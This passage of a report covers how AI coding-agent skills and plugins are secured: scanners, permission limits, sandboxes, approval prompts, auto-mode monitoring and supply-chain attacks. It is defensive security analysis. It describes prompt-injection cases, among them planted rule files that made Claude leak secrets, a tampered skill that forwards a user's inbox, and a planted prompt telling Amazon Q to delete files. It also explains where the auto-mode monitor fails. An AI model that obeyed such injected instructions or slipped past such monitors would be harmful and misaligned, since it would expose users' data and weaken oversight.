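Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620 as malicious, and they confirmed 400 of those. Many of the other 220 were harmless skills that installed software from the internet or used a password to reach a remote service. To settle such cases, a reviewer often had to look at what the skill would download. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which presents a collection of skills for testing scanners, found that scanners based on language models also flag harmless skills that install helper programs, run commands or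 ask for access tokens.

For similar reasons, *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, treats scanner results as alerts, not labels. Many cases remain unclear in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 182,699 skill records from several sources and labels each according to what its source supports. Only 8,779 are labelled malicious, while 29,840 are "uncertain", often because the only evidence was a suspicious scanner result. Another 1,451 are "vulnerable", meaning they have a weakness but nothing shows that the author meant harm.

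JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, makes a similar distinction in its scanner. According to JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, "malicious" means the scanner has found high-confidence proof of malicious behaviour, while "suspicious" means the behaviour could be malicious or harmless, depending on context the scanner doesn't have. JFrog's example of suspicious behaviour is a skill that tells an agent to install another, unverified skill from GitHub. This could be a way to deliver malware, or the author might need the other skill.

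JFrog rates malicious skills as critical severity and suspicious ones as high. Customers set their own policies, but JFrog's sample policies block downloads of malicious skills and only alert the security team to suspicious ones. NVIDIA, by contrast, recommends blocking a release over a high-severity finding. JFrog's approach seems better for installation because it doesn't treat the scanner's lack of information as evidence against the author. NVIDIA's stricter rule makes more sense before release, when the people who wrote the skill can explain it.

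### Why official skills need scanning too

Reputable publishers make honest mistakes, so their skills can be unsafe even when no account has been stolen. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses in 23 of the repositories, nearly a third. Some of these skills let outside text determine which commands the agent ran, and others skipped an approval step or exposed private data. Most of the weaknesses were minor, and the researchers rated only ten as medium or high severity. Still, checking who published the skills would not have revealed any of them.

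Skills can also be dangerous in combination. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that saves a copy of the user's credentials in a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. Each has a legitimate purpose, but if a malicious web page gets the agent to use one and then the other, the credentials become public. The researchers' scanner checks all the installed skills together for such combinations, and it found two among the 1,587. A scanner that skipped official skills would miss any combination that included one, so official skills are worth scanning even if their publishers never lose control of their accounts.

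Deciding whether a serious verdict should block an official skill is harder. If harmful releases from official sources are rare, most serious verdicts against official skills may be false alarms. An agent that permanently refused every flagged official skill would then mostly harm honest publishers and their users.

Temporary blocks would do less damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise marketplaces to hold back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them. They limit this to critical findings because these suggest an actual attack, while lower-severity ones only show that a skill exposes the user to more risk. For an official skill, the reviewer could approve the exact version the scanner flagged, and everyone could then install it. The reviewer should confirm the release with the publisher through a channel other than the account that uploaded it, since an attacker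 who controls the account could otherwise explain away the finding.

Official updates sometimes fix security flaws, so even a temporary block caused by a false alarm could leave users with the vulnerable version until someone reviews the new one. A marketplace that adopts this rule therefore needs enough reviewers to clear official updates quickly, including at weekends.

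## The case for limiting what any skill can do

Some packages will be harmful even though their publisher has a good record or a scan found nothing wrong. The third position is therefore to let packages from any source run, but to give each one so little access that a harmful one can't do much damage.

The best argument for limiting what skills can do is that nobody has to identify the harmful package first. If the dice-rolling skill can't read private files or use the network, it can't steal a password. That holds whether its author was malicious from the start, an attacker later took over the author's account, or a web page tricked the agent into misusing a legitimate skill.

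Limits also make the other checks less critical. A scanner can't easily tell whether a line that starts a text editor is dangerous, but that matters much less if the plugin can't send anything out. A registry with too few reviewers could release an official update sooner if the new version has no more access than the old one.

### Least privilege

This idea is called least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, which is that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes two more principles from the 1975 paper. The system should check every access, not just the first, and refuse anything that nobody has explicitly allowed.

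Web browsers tried two ways of running strangers' code in the 1990s. Microsoft's ActiveX let a web page install a small program. The browser showed the user who had signed it, and if the user accepted, the program ran with all of the user's rights. Sun Microsystems' Java applets were also small programs in web pages. The browser ran unsigned applets from any site, but it didn't let them read the user's files or connect to any server except the one they came from.

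A signed ActiveX program with a bug could give attackers the user's full rights, even if its publisher was honest. Java relied on its sandbox having no holes, but attackers repeatedly found some. The sandbox also ruled out many useful programs, so Sun later gave signed applets wider access, which meant users again had to decide whom to trust. Agent developers now face much the same choice, and most skills today run more like ActiveX programs than like applets.

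### Permissions that come with the session

A skill usually has no permissions of its own, but any skill the agent loads can use the agent's permissions for the session. In Claude Code, for example, users can write "allow" rules, which Anthropic says let the agent use a tool without manual approval. If a user allows all git commands while fixing a bug, a skill loaded an hour later can also have the agent run git commands without approval, because the rule applies to the tool regardless of the reason for using it.

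Claude Code plugins inherit even more access because they run with the user's privileges, and Red Hat points out that no part of them runs in a sandbox.

Red Hat also describes a problem with inherited trust in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files in the user's project and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Researchers at Pluto Security showed that anyone who could add a file to the project could use this to steer the model. They tested five sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, and all five got it to leak local secrets. Anthropic closed the report because the plugin was working as designed. The user had already marked the project folder as trusted, and that trust covered the instructions inside it.

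### What a skill's declarations grant

In Claude Code, the allowed-tools field in a skill's header lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for approval. Despite the field's name, every other tool remains available under the user's normal settings, according to Anthropic. A skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still lead the agent to run commands, though the user may see a prompt first.

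How much the field grants depends on how the author writes it, as three of Anthropic's own example skills show:

- A skill for saving code changes pre-approves three git commands.
- A skill for drawing charts pre-approves only the script that comes with it.
- A skill for mapping a codebase pre-approves any command that starts with `python3`, which covers almost anything a Python program can do.

A second field, disallowed-tools, does take tools away. But the skill's author writes that field too, so it helps prevent accidents but doesn't stop a malicious author. The restriction also ends when the user sends the next message, while the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. "Deny" rules in users' own settings protect them more firmly and apply to all skills. Users can also turn off the shell commands that skills run while loading, except in skills that come with Claude Code or that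 an organisation manages centrally.

In Hermes, a skill can gain access to an API key by declaring the key in its header. Hermes normally withholds many sensitive settings from the commands and scripts the agent runs, but when it loads such a skill, it automatically starts passing on the declared key, as Nous Research explains. The key is then available to the agent's commands in general, not just to the skill's own script. Hermes still withholds its own most sensitive credentials, such as the keys it uses to pay for language models.

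OpenClaw uses capability consent, a review of what a plugin can do, but exempts official plugins. OpenClaw's *Plugins CLI* lists the option to accept capabilities under installing, enabling and reloading a plugin. Users confirm that they accept a plugin's source separately, with the `--force` option, which doesn't approve any capabilities.

OpenClaw can reuse an earlier acceptance if it is still valid. An update that adds a capability should therefore lead to a new review, but one that misuses a capability the user has already accepted probably won't.

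### Sandboxes for files and network

OpenAI's Codex has the strictest defaults of the four agents compared here. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically limits Codex's local actions to the current workspace (the project folder) and by default blocks network access. OpenAI says Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. Because the operating system enforces these limits, no wording in a SKILL.md file can remove them, although it might persuade the user to approve an exception.

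OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one allows only reading, one allows changes inside the workspace, and one removes the sandbox. Users can also write their own profiles, though OpenAI still labelled this a beta feature in May 2026. Custom profiles set rules for files and network addresses. For example, they can allow particular web domains and make chosen files unreadable, which OpenAI suggests for local secrets. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex reach expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

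Hermes lets users choose where the agent runs commands. If commands run directly on the user's machine, nothing isolates them, and Hermes relies on its checks for dangerous commands. Hermes also stops its file-editing tools from changing sensitive files such as SSH keys, but this protection doesn't cover terminal commands. Nous Research presents this protection as a way to reduce accidents, not to contain a hostile agent.

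Users can instead have Hermes run commands in a container, a sandbox with its own file system. Hermes then skips the dangerous-command checks, because a destructive command can't harm the main system. Its Docker containers have few system privileges, can run at most 256 processes and start without the user's keys. But the standard security settings that Nous Research lists don't cut off the network. If a skill declares that it needs a key and Hermes passes it into the container, a malicious script could send that key elsewhere.

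The table compares the four products, based on documentation from May to November 2026 and, for OpenClaw's plugins, a security advisory from March.

| Product | Default limits | What loosens them | Stricter options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules for tools; no sandbox around plugin code | The user's "allow" rules; a skill's allowed-tools field, for one turn | "Deny" rules; turning off skills' shell commands |
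| OpenAI Codex | Sandbox that allows changes only in the workspace and blocks the network | User approval; the full-access profile | The read-only profile; unreadable files; a list of allowed domains |
| OpenClaw | Capability consent for plugins, except official ones; plugins run inside the agent's own process | Accepting a plugin's capabilities | Lists of allowed or forbidden plugins |
| Hermes Agent | Checks on dangerous commands; no isolation on the user's own machine | User approval; keys that a skill declares; turning the checks off | Running commands in a container; "deny" rules |

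### What a compromised calendar skill could reach

Suppose a skill adds events to a user's online calendar with a script that logs in using a saved access token. An attacker then takes over the publisher's account and releases a version that tries to steal data.

With full permissions, the script can do whatever the user can. It could copy documents, saved passwords and the keys to other services, send them to any address, and install a program that keeps running after the user deletes the skill.

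Now suppose the skill's header lists permission to read the calendar token and use the network, and the agent blocks everything else. The script can no longer copy other passwords or install programs, but if it can connect to any address, it can still send the token to the attacker. The agent also has to treat the listed permissions as a limit, which Claude Code doesn't do with allowed-tools. And because the attacker controls the update, they can add permissions to the header. The list only protects the user if the agent notices the additions and either refuses them or asks the user.

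A sandbox like the Codex default keeps the script from reaching either the attacker's server or the calendar, so the user has to open the network before the skill can work. If they allow only the calendar provider's address, the skill works and the script can't send the token directly to the attacker's server. The script could still delete events or share them with strangers, because the calendar service allows both. A token that permits only adding events would prevent most of that, if the provider offers one.

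The skill might instead reach the calendar through a connector, which links the agent to an online service. Codex can then ask for approval when the connector's tool is labeled as having side effects, and always asks when the tool is labeled as destructive. These labels come with the tool, so this protection depends on their being accurate.

### Enforcing permissions for each skill

SkillGuard, the system built by Pan and colleagues, gives each skill an enforced list of permissions, modelled on the ones that Android apps declare. It works in three steps:

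1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's declared permissions to the session's policy.
2. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call needs, such as reading a file or posting to the web. For a terminal command, a small separate agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to.
3. It blocks actions that need an undeclared permission, and can ask the user about sensitive ones.

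SkillGuard was tested on tampered skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark. One of these, a skill for editing Word documents, has an extra "backup" step that secretly sends the document to an outside server. The original skill didn't need to post anything to the web, so its permission list didn't include that, and SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three agents. Each skill had a safe version and two tampered ones, one with a harmful instruction that blended in with the rest of the skill and one with an obvious harmful instruction. SkillGuard reduced the success rate of the blended attacks from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of the obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0%. The results varied a lot between agents. For blended attacks, the rate fell from 24% to 6% in Codex and from 78% to 54% in Gemini CLI.

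With SkillGuard, the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's legitimate task fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. All of that loss came from Codex, whose successes fell from 40 in 41 runs to 32. Many users would turn off a security feature that broke a fifth of their tasks, though Pan and colleagues call the overall decrease slight. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average, and Codex took almost twice as long per run.

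These tests cover only part of the problem of a stolen publisher account. The researchers wrote each permission list by studying the safe version of the skill, and the attacks didn't change the list. Someone who controls the publisher's account could change the skill and its list together. An agent would need to keep the old list until somebody approves a new one to get the protection SkillGuard showed in the tests.

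Useful skills often need powerful permissions, so a long list of permissions isn't a sign of malice. Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and classified the permissions that the skills' instructions called for. About three quarters fell into the levels they labelled "dangerous" or "system". A product that refused all such permissions would have few skills left.

### Working out what a task needs

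A permission list has to cover everything a skill might do, but most tasks need only part of it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill that tracks how long the user spends on focused work. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill only needs to read its local records. But the skill also told the agent to collect details about the computer and its command history, and to send the report to someone on Telegram.

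Wu and colleagues built SkillScope to find such actions. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates requests that a user might make, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. An action counts as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. SkillScope found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%. They appeared in the written instructions of 5,541 skills and in the code of 1,498, and some skills had them in both. Many of these skills may just be carelessly written, since the test doesn't measure intent.

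Deleting the excessive actions from a skill can break it, because an action that is excessive for one task may be essential for another. When the researchers deleted them from a test set, the skills could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. SkillScope instead rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when the user's request requires it. With this approach, the skills could complete all 249 tasks, and the number of excessive actions across the test tasks fell from 472 to 54.

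The rewritten skills are a weaker barrier than a sandbox because the model has to read and follow the new conditions. Some of the 54 remaining cases happened because the model missed a condition among the surrounding text. Rewriting a skill also invalidates its publisher's signature, so a marketplace that used SkillScope would have to sign the new version itself.

*Aletheia* (2026) applies a similar test to the permissions that coding agents' rule files request. It runs a task with all of the requested permissions, then reruns it in a sandbox with one permission removed and the instructions unchanged. If the agent is blocked but completes the task another way, the permission was unnecessary for that task.

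A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. For 29.8–33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to services such as Outlook, two or more minimal sets were sufficient, and each allowed operations that the others didn't. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. For example, a hypothetical skill might be able to do its job either by reading every calendar or by reading and editing a single one. Which is safer depends on what the user most wants to protect.

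Simple risk ratings aren't enough to choose between permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that Microsoft's own risk scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 of a service's functions and one that reaches 355.

Current models aren't very good at choosing their own permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege. In another benchmark, AuthBench, coding agents often granted permissions that a task didn't need and left out ones that it did.

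Training can help models limit subagents to the access they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses skills as training material because their step-by-step instructions indicate which tools and files each step requires. The researchers had an AI agent work through tasks based on skills and hand steps to subagents with matching permissions, then trained two smaller models on the 2,871 successful examples. In the larger model, the precision of tool permissions (roughly, the share of granted access that the subagent needed) rose from 59.9% to 73.3%, and the precision of file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%. The model also completed more tasks, so tighter permissions didn't make it less useful. However, about 40% of the file access it granted was still unnecessary.

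### Harm that limits don't prevent

A sandbox around the commands an agent runs doesn't restrict code that is part of the agent program. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory from 3 March, states that OpenClaw's plugins run in the agent's own process and that OpenClaw treats them as trusted code. The advisory concerns a function that lets plugins run commands on the computer. It rates the issue medium severity and lists version 2026.2.19 as the fix, but describes the change as a clarification of what OpenClaw trusts.

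A plugin that runs in the same process as the agent program can generally use whatever files, keys and connections the program has. Capability consent shows the user what such a plugin is meant to do but doesn't enforce those limits, so the user has to trust the plugin to do nothing else. The plugins for Hermes's desktop app have the same weakness.

The usual remedy is to run add-ons as separate programs, as agents already do with local MCP servers. Hermes, for instance, gives each server only a few basic settings and the keys the user has configured for it. Running a server separately doesn't by itself stop it from reading the user's files, but it allows a sandbox to restrict what that server can access.

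Other skills, such as those that deploy websites, need both a key and a network connection, which is the same access a thief would want. They stop working if the agent blocks either one. At best, the agent can limit them to a key that works for one website and a connection to one hosting service. These limits won't stop an attacker who wants to deface that website.

Permissions also can't stop a skill from using permitted actions for a harmful purpose. One tampered email skill from SkillInject included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. SkillGuard allowed this because forwarding a message needs the same permissions as sending one. It also missed a malicious instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, because ordinary editing involves reading and writing the same file.

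Pan and colleagues suggest limiting which web addresses each skill can contact. That would stop a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't stop the forwarding attack if the messages went out through the user's normal email service. To stop that, the agent would need to limit who can receive the messages.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits on recipients, file paths and amounts of money as well as on tools. It also describes newer systems that work out the limits from the user's request, though a manipulated request could lead them to grant too much. It argues that researchers should measure how often a system blocks legitimate actions and how much work it makes for users, not just how many attacks it stops.

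When a permission is legitimate for some tasks and dangerous for others, SkillGuard can ask the user. Pan and colleagues expect real users to block some of the attacks that got through. But their tests automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so the results don't show how many attacks users would have blocked.

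## The case for leaving the decision to users and organisations

A skill that uploads files to an outside server might be stealing them or making the weekly backup its user asked for. The user usually knows which. The fourth position is therefore that vendors should show people where a package came from, what a scanner found and what access it requests, and let whoever would suffer from a mistake decide.

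No single rule suits everyone. A hospital may want to block every package its staff haven't reviewed, including Anthropic's, while a hobbyist with a spare laptop that holds no passwords can try almost anything with little risk. A security researcher may need skills that a scanner rates as dangerous. Fixed rules get some of these cases wrong. Hermes, for example, can refuse to install one of Anthropic's skills because the skill reads an API key, and the user can't override the refusal.

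People who are blocked from installing a skill often look for a way around the rule. A skill is only a folder, so they may copy it in by hand, and then no reviewer has checked it or knows it is there. If they can ask for an exception instead, a reviewer can look at the package, approve one version and keep a record.

The person who installs a package doesn't always bear the risk. When a developer adds a plugin to a work computer, their employer and its customers may have the most to lose. That is a good reason for organisations, rather than individual staff, to decide what runs on their machines.

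### How people answer approval prompts

The simplest way to leave a decision to users is to ask them. When Hermes asks about a dangerous command, the user can allow it once, allow that kind of command for the session, allow it permanently or refuse.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless.

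In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing the prompts. But real users' settings suggest they are tired of prompts too. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written rules to pre-approve shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad, such as ones allowing any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission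 checks bypassed altogether.

Phone users had similar trouble with Android, which used to list an app's permissions before installing it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app needed them, which gives users more context. OpenClaw's capability consent is closer to the older design because it shows a list before the user has seen the plugin do anything.

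People may take more care over installing a package than over approving the fiftieth command of the day. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest people read some approval requests. Installations are also much rarer than commands, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test them.

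Showing users fewer permission prompts should also help. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands that stay inside the sandbox don't need approval.

### Letting a second model approve commands

Another way to ask fewer questions is to have a second model answer the easy ones. Hermes does this by default, and since August 2026 so has Claude Code on several of its plans. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, handles each action in up to four steps:

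1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those that the user's narrow rules permit. It sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later.
3. It sends everything else to the second model for a quick yes or no. Anthropic has told this model to block when in doubt.
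4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.

When the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary prompts.

In the original design, the second model received the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude had read. This made the decision harder to influence with a plausible excuse from Claude or an instruction hidden in a web page. A separate check looks for hidden instructions in what Claude reads and warns Claude about them.

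The second model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only six that testers had refused.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully, which few people keep doing for long, judging by the experiment.

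Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides only limited evidence for the second model. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models running without permission checks, so auto mode had very little left to prevent.

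Auto mode takes individual decisions away from the user, but users and organisations can still set the policy for them. By default, the second model treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, so an organisation has to list its other servers and storage. It can also add actions that the model must never approve, even if a user asks for them.

Some vendors keep a few decisions for themselves. For example, Nous Research's Hermes blocks commands that would wipe the whole file system, and users cannot override the block. Few people would object, because almost nobody wants to run such a command and the damage is permanent.

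### Lists of permitted packages

Organisations can make one decision for all their staff. In Claude Code, an administrator can set a list of permitted marketplaces, and users can add only those. An empty list blocks all marketplaces, including Anthropic's official one. If the administrator sets no list, users can add any marketplace.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the list before it downloads anything, whenever a user adds a marketplace or installs or updates a plugin. So if an administrator bans a marketplace that a user has already added, Claude Code stops installing or updating plugins from it. Users can't override the list. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting with the same name for Copilot's terminal program and the VS Code editor, as a public preview.

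The list covers whole marketplaces, not individual plugins, so permitting a large public marketplace permits whatever its owner adds later. An organisation that wants more control can permit only its own marketplace and stock it with plugins it has reviewed. Like Hermes's plugin catalogue, that marketplace can pin each plugin to the reviewed version.

Administrators can also choose plugins for people. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes four settings: hidden, available, installed by default and required. Users can't remove a required plugin, and in Claude Code its hooks run on their computers, so one bad decision by an administrator can affect everyone. Anthropic tells administrators to review a plugin's hooks before making it required.

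These controls have gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- When someone adds a marketplace through the Claude apps, Claude checks it against the organisation's list, but it doesn't recheck marketplaces that people added earlier.
- The list doesn't cover plugin files that users upload, which administrators have to turn off separately.
- Anthropic's built-in marketplaces are exempt from the list in the Claude apps.
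- If a user belongs to two groups with different settings for a plugin, the more permissive setting applies.
- A settings file on an employee's computer doesn't apply to sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud.

The last of these comes from Anthropic's guide to managed settings, which organisations impose on their users. According to the same guide, if an organisation sends settings to a computer by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses only the highest-ranked set, apart from a few settings, and doesn't warn that it has ignored the other sets.

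### Rules and waivers for individual skills

*Manage Skill Policies* describes how organisations can set rules in JFrog's registry to block skills that its scanner has found to be malicious or that have known vulnerabilities above a chosen severity. An administrator can also list permitted skills by name, version and location. Each rule can apply to the whole organisation or to particular projects, so a team working on payments can have stricter rules than one building prototypes.

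Another rule can still block a skill that is on the permitted list. When a rule blocks a skill, the agent names the rule, and the user can ask for a waiver, which is a recorded exception.

JFrog's waivers for ordinary software packages show how such exceptions can work. Each rule can grant waivers automatically, send requests to a named group of reviewers or allow no waivers (JFrog, *Configure Waiver Handling in Policy*). The reviewers must give a reason for their decision and can grant a waiver permanently or for up to a year (JFrog, *Approve or reject a waiver request*). When a temporary waiver expires, the rule applies to the package again (JFrog, *Manage Waivers*).

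If skills had a similar process, an exception for the plugin that opens notes in a text editor could expire, so that someone would have to look at the plugin again.

JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry* describes a role whose holders can use unknown skills immediately, without a scan, policy check or waiver. This makes sense for people who investigate new skills, but an attacker who tricked one of them would face fewer obstacles.

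JFrog's rules for skills were still a preview feature. Administrators could write them, but the rules blocked nothing until a senior administrator turned on enforcement. Even with enforcement on, the code editor Cursor may load a blocked skill's text into the conversation, and JFrog advises users to start a new chat to clear it.

### OpenClaw's install policy

OpenClaw lets the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, write the rule as a program. OpenClaw's *Skills config* describes how this install policy works:

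1. OpenClaw puts the new skill or plugin in a temporary location.
2. It runs the operator's program and tells it the package's name, where it came from and where the files are.
3. The program answers "allow", "warn" or "block". It must give a reason for a warning or a block, and it can list individual findings.
4. OpenClaw continues, asks the user or stops, depending on the answer.

For example, a program could answer:

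```
{
  "protocolVersion": 1,
  "decision": "warn",
  "reason": "This plugin starts another program."
}
```

When a package gets a warning, OpenClaw shows the reason and asks the user to type the package's name to install it anyway. This takes more thought than pressing "y". OpenClaw then runs the program again before installing the package, in case the result has changed. If the warning is too long to show in full, OpenClaw blocks the installation instead of showing only part of the warning.

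Users can't override a block, even with `--force`. OpenClaw also blocks an installation if the program that checks it crashes, gives an invalid answer or takes longer than the time limit (ten seconds by default). This protects the operator when the program fails, but a bug in the program could stop every installation and update, including security fixes.

The program can use any evidence the operator chooses. OpenClaw's sample program blocks plugins from local folders and allows everything else. A more careful operator could have the program run a scanner, block known malware from any source, and warn about less certain findings. The program could also check official plugins, which OpenClaw exempts from some of its own checks.

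The install policy's weakness is that it is off by default and someone has to supply the program. Ready-made versions can help. Cisco's *Scanner policies* describes one for its DefenseClaw tool, which considers a scanner's findings, how confident the scanner is, who signed the package and where it came from. But operators still have to know that they need a policy and set one up.

### OWASP's baseline for organisations

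OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, offers a starting point. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) lists ten kinds of risk, from malicious skills to a lack of governance, and recommends four controls for organisations:

- keep approved skills in a private registry
- scan skills automatically as part of existing security checks
- require approval before updating skills that are in production use
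- keep an inventory of every skill installed across the organisation

It also recommends using cryptographic fingerprints to pin skills and the software they depend on, running skills in a sandbox and logging what they do. The inventory is probably the best place to start, because an organisation that doesn't know who has installed a skill can't remove it after an incident.

Registries do not yet support some of the recommended safeguards. OWASP recommends refusing all unsigned skills, but the standard skill format has no field for a signature, so such a ban would probably rule out most public skills. An organisation could get much of the same benefit by reviewing a skill and signing its own copy.

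The guidance is also an early version (0.5) and needs some checking. For instance, it states that every malicious skill Snyk confirmed combined harmful code with harmful instructions, but Snyk's researchers put the figure at 91%.

### People without a security team

Most of these controls need an administrator, and many people who run agents don't have one. OWASP asks individual users to install only from trusted publishers, understand the permissions they grant and review their skills from time to time. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* suggests that before installing a skill, users should be wary of authors who have published more than 200 skills, check that the skill's permissions fit its purpose, and search its text for web addresses they don't recognise.

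This is reasonable advice, but most people would find it hard to follow well. Tencent found 29,196 different web domains in the skills it scanned, and few users could tell which were safe. It also found a skill with a remote-control backdoor that had passed ClawHub's checks. The skill's documentation looked professional, and the permissions it asked for suited its stated purpose.

A high download count doesn't show that a skill is safe. Researchers at the security company Silverfort found a flaw in ClawHub that let anyone inflate a skill's download count, and they used it to push a test skill to the top of the rankings.

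For users who never open the settings, good defaults matter more than having a choice. A vendor could make installation safe enough for them and still let organisations and experts change the rules.

### Agents that run unattended

An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, and it may also choose skills for itself. According to Tencent, OpenClaw's agent favoured skills with high download counts, so it could install the skill that Silverfort had pushed up the rankings without a person considering it.

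Products usually block an action when no user is available to approve it. Hermes blocks dangerous commands in scheduled jobs unless the user has approved that kind of command in advance, and it treats a prompt left unanswered for five minutes as a refusal. When Claude Code runs in auto mode without a user present, repeated blocks end the session. If the install policy raises a warning during an automatic installation, OpenClaw blocks the installation until someone reviews it or changes the policy.

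These defaults are safe, but they can stop useful work until morning. Hermes users can avoid this by telling it to approve everything in scheduled jobs, but that removes the protection when nobody is watching. It would be safer to install and review the skills a job needs beforehand, and to approve only the commands it needs.

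## How often trusted sources deliver harmful code

The four positions differ partly because people disagree about how much a trusted source lowers the risk. The more often attackers get harmful code into official packages, the weaker the case for exempting them from checks.

Since July 2025, trusted names have come to carry harmful code, or nearly done so, in four main ways:

- Attackers take over a genuine publisher's account or build system (the automated process that turns source code into a release).
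- An impostor gets a listing in a marketplace that people trust.
- A publisher turns malicious, or someone else picks up a name that its owner has abandoned.
- The system that proves who published a package has a flaw.

These call for different defences. Identity checks, for example, stop impostors but not account thieves.

Most of the well-documented cases involve ordinary software packages and editor extensions, which have been around longer than skills. They are still useful evidence because many agent plugins and MCP servers reach users through the same registries.

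### Takeovers of genuine publishers

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the VS Code editor. On 13 July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the extension's public source code instructing the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon didn't notice and released the prompt to users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Tagletech's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports nearly one million installs of the extension.

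The build system for the Amazon Q Developer extension held a GitHub token with too much access, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). An attacker used the token to change the extension's code, and the release process included the change automatically. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the attacker's code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error kept it from calling the assistant successfully. AWS concluded that the code hadn't changed anything in customers' systems. None of Amazon's checks had stopped the release, so users were lucky that the attacker made a mistake.

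The attack on Nx did far more damage. Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, and developers install it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, lists 19 malicious versions of Nx packages. When installed, these versions searched the computer for passwords and keys, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories.

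The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Nx, or about 5 hours and 20 minutes according to the security company StepSecurity. Some people got one without deciding to update, because the project's VS Code extension automatically ran the newest version of Nx, according to isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*.

TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that the stolen data was in more than 1,400 public repositories. According to BeyondMachines, researchers at the security company Wiz found over 1,000 GitHub tokens there that still worked, along with dozens of cloud and npm credentials. Two days after the first attack, someone used leaked GitHub credentials to make private repositories public.

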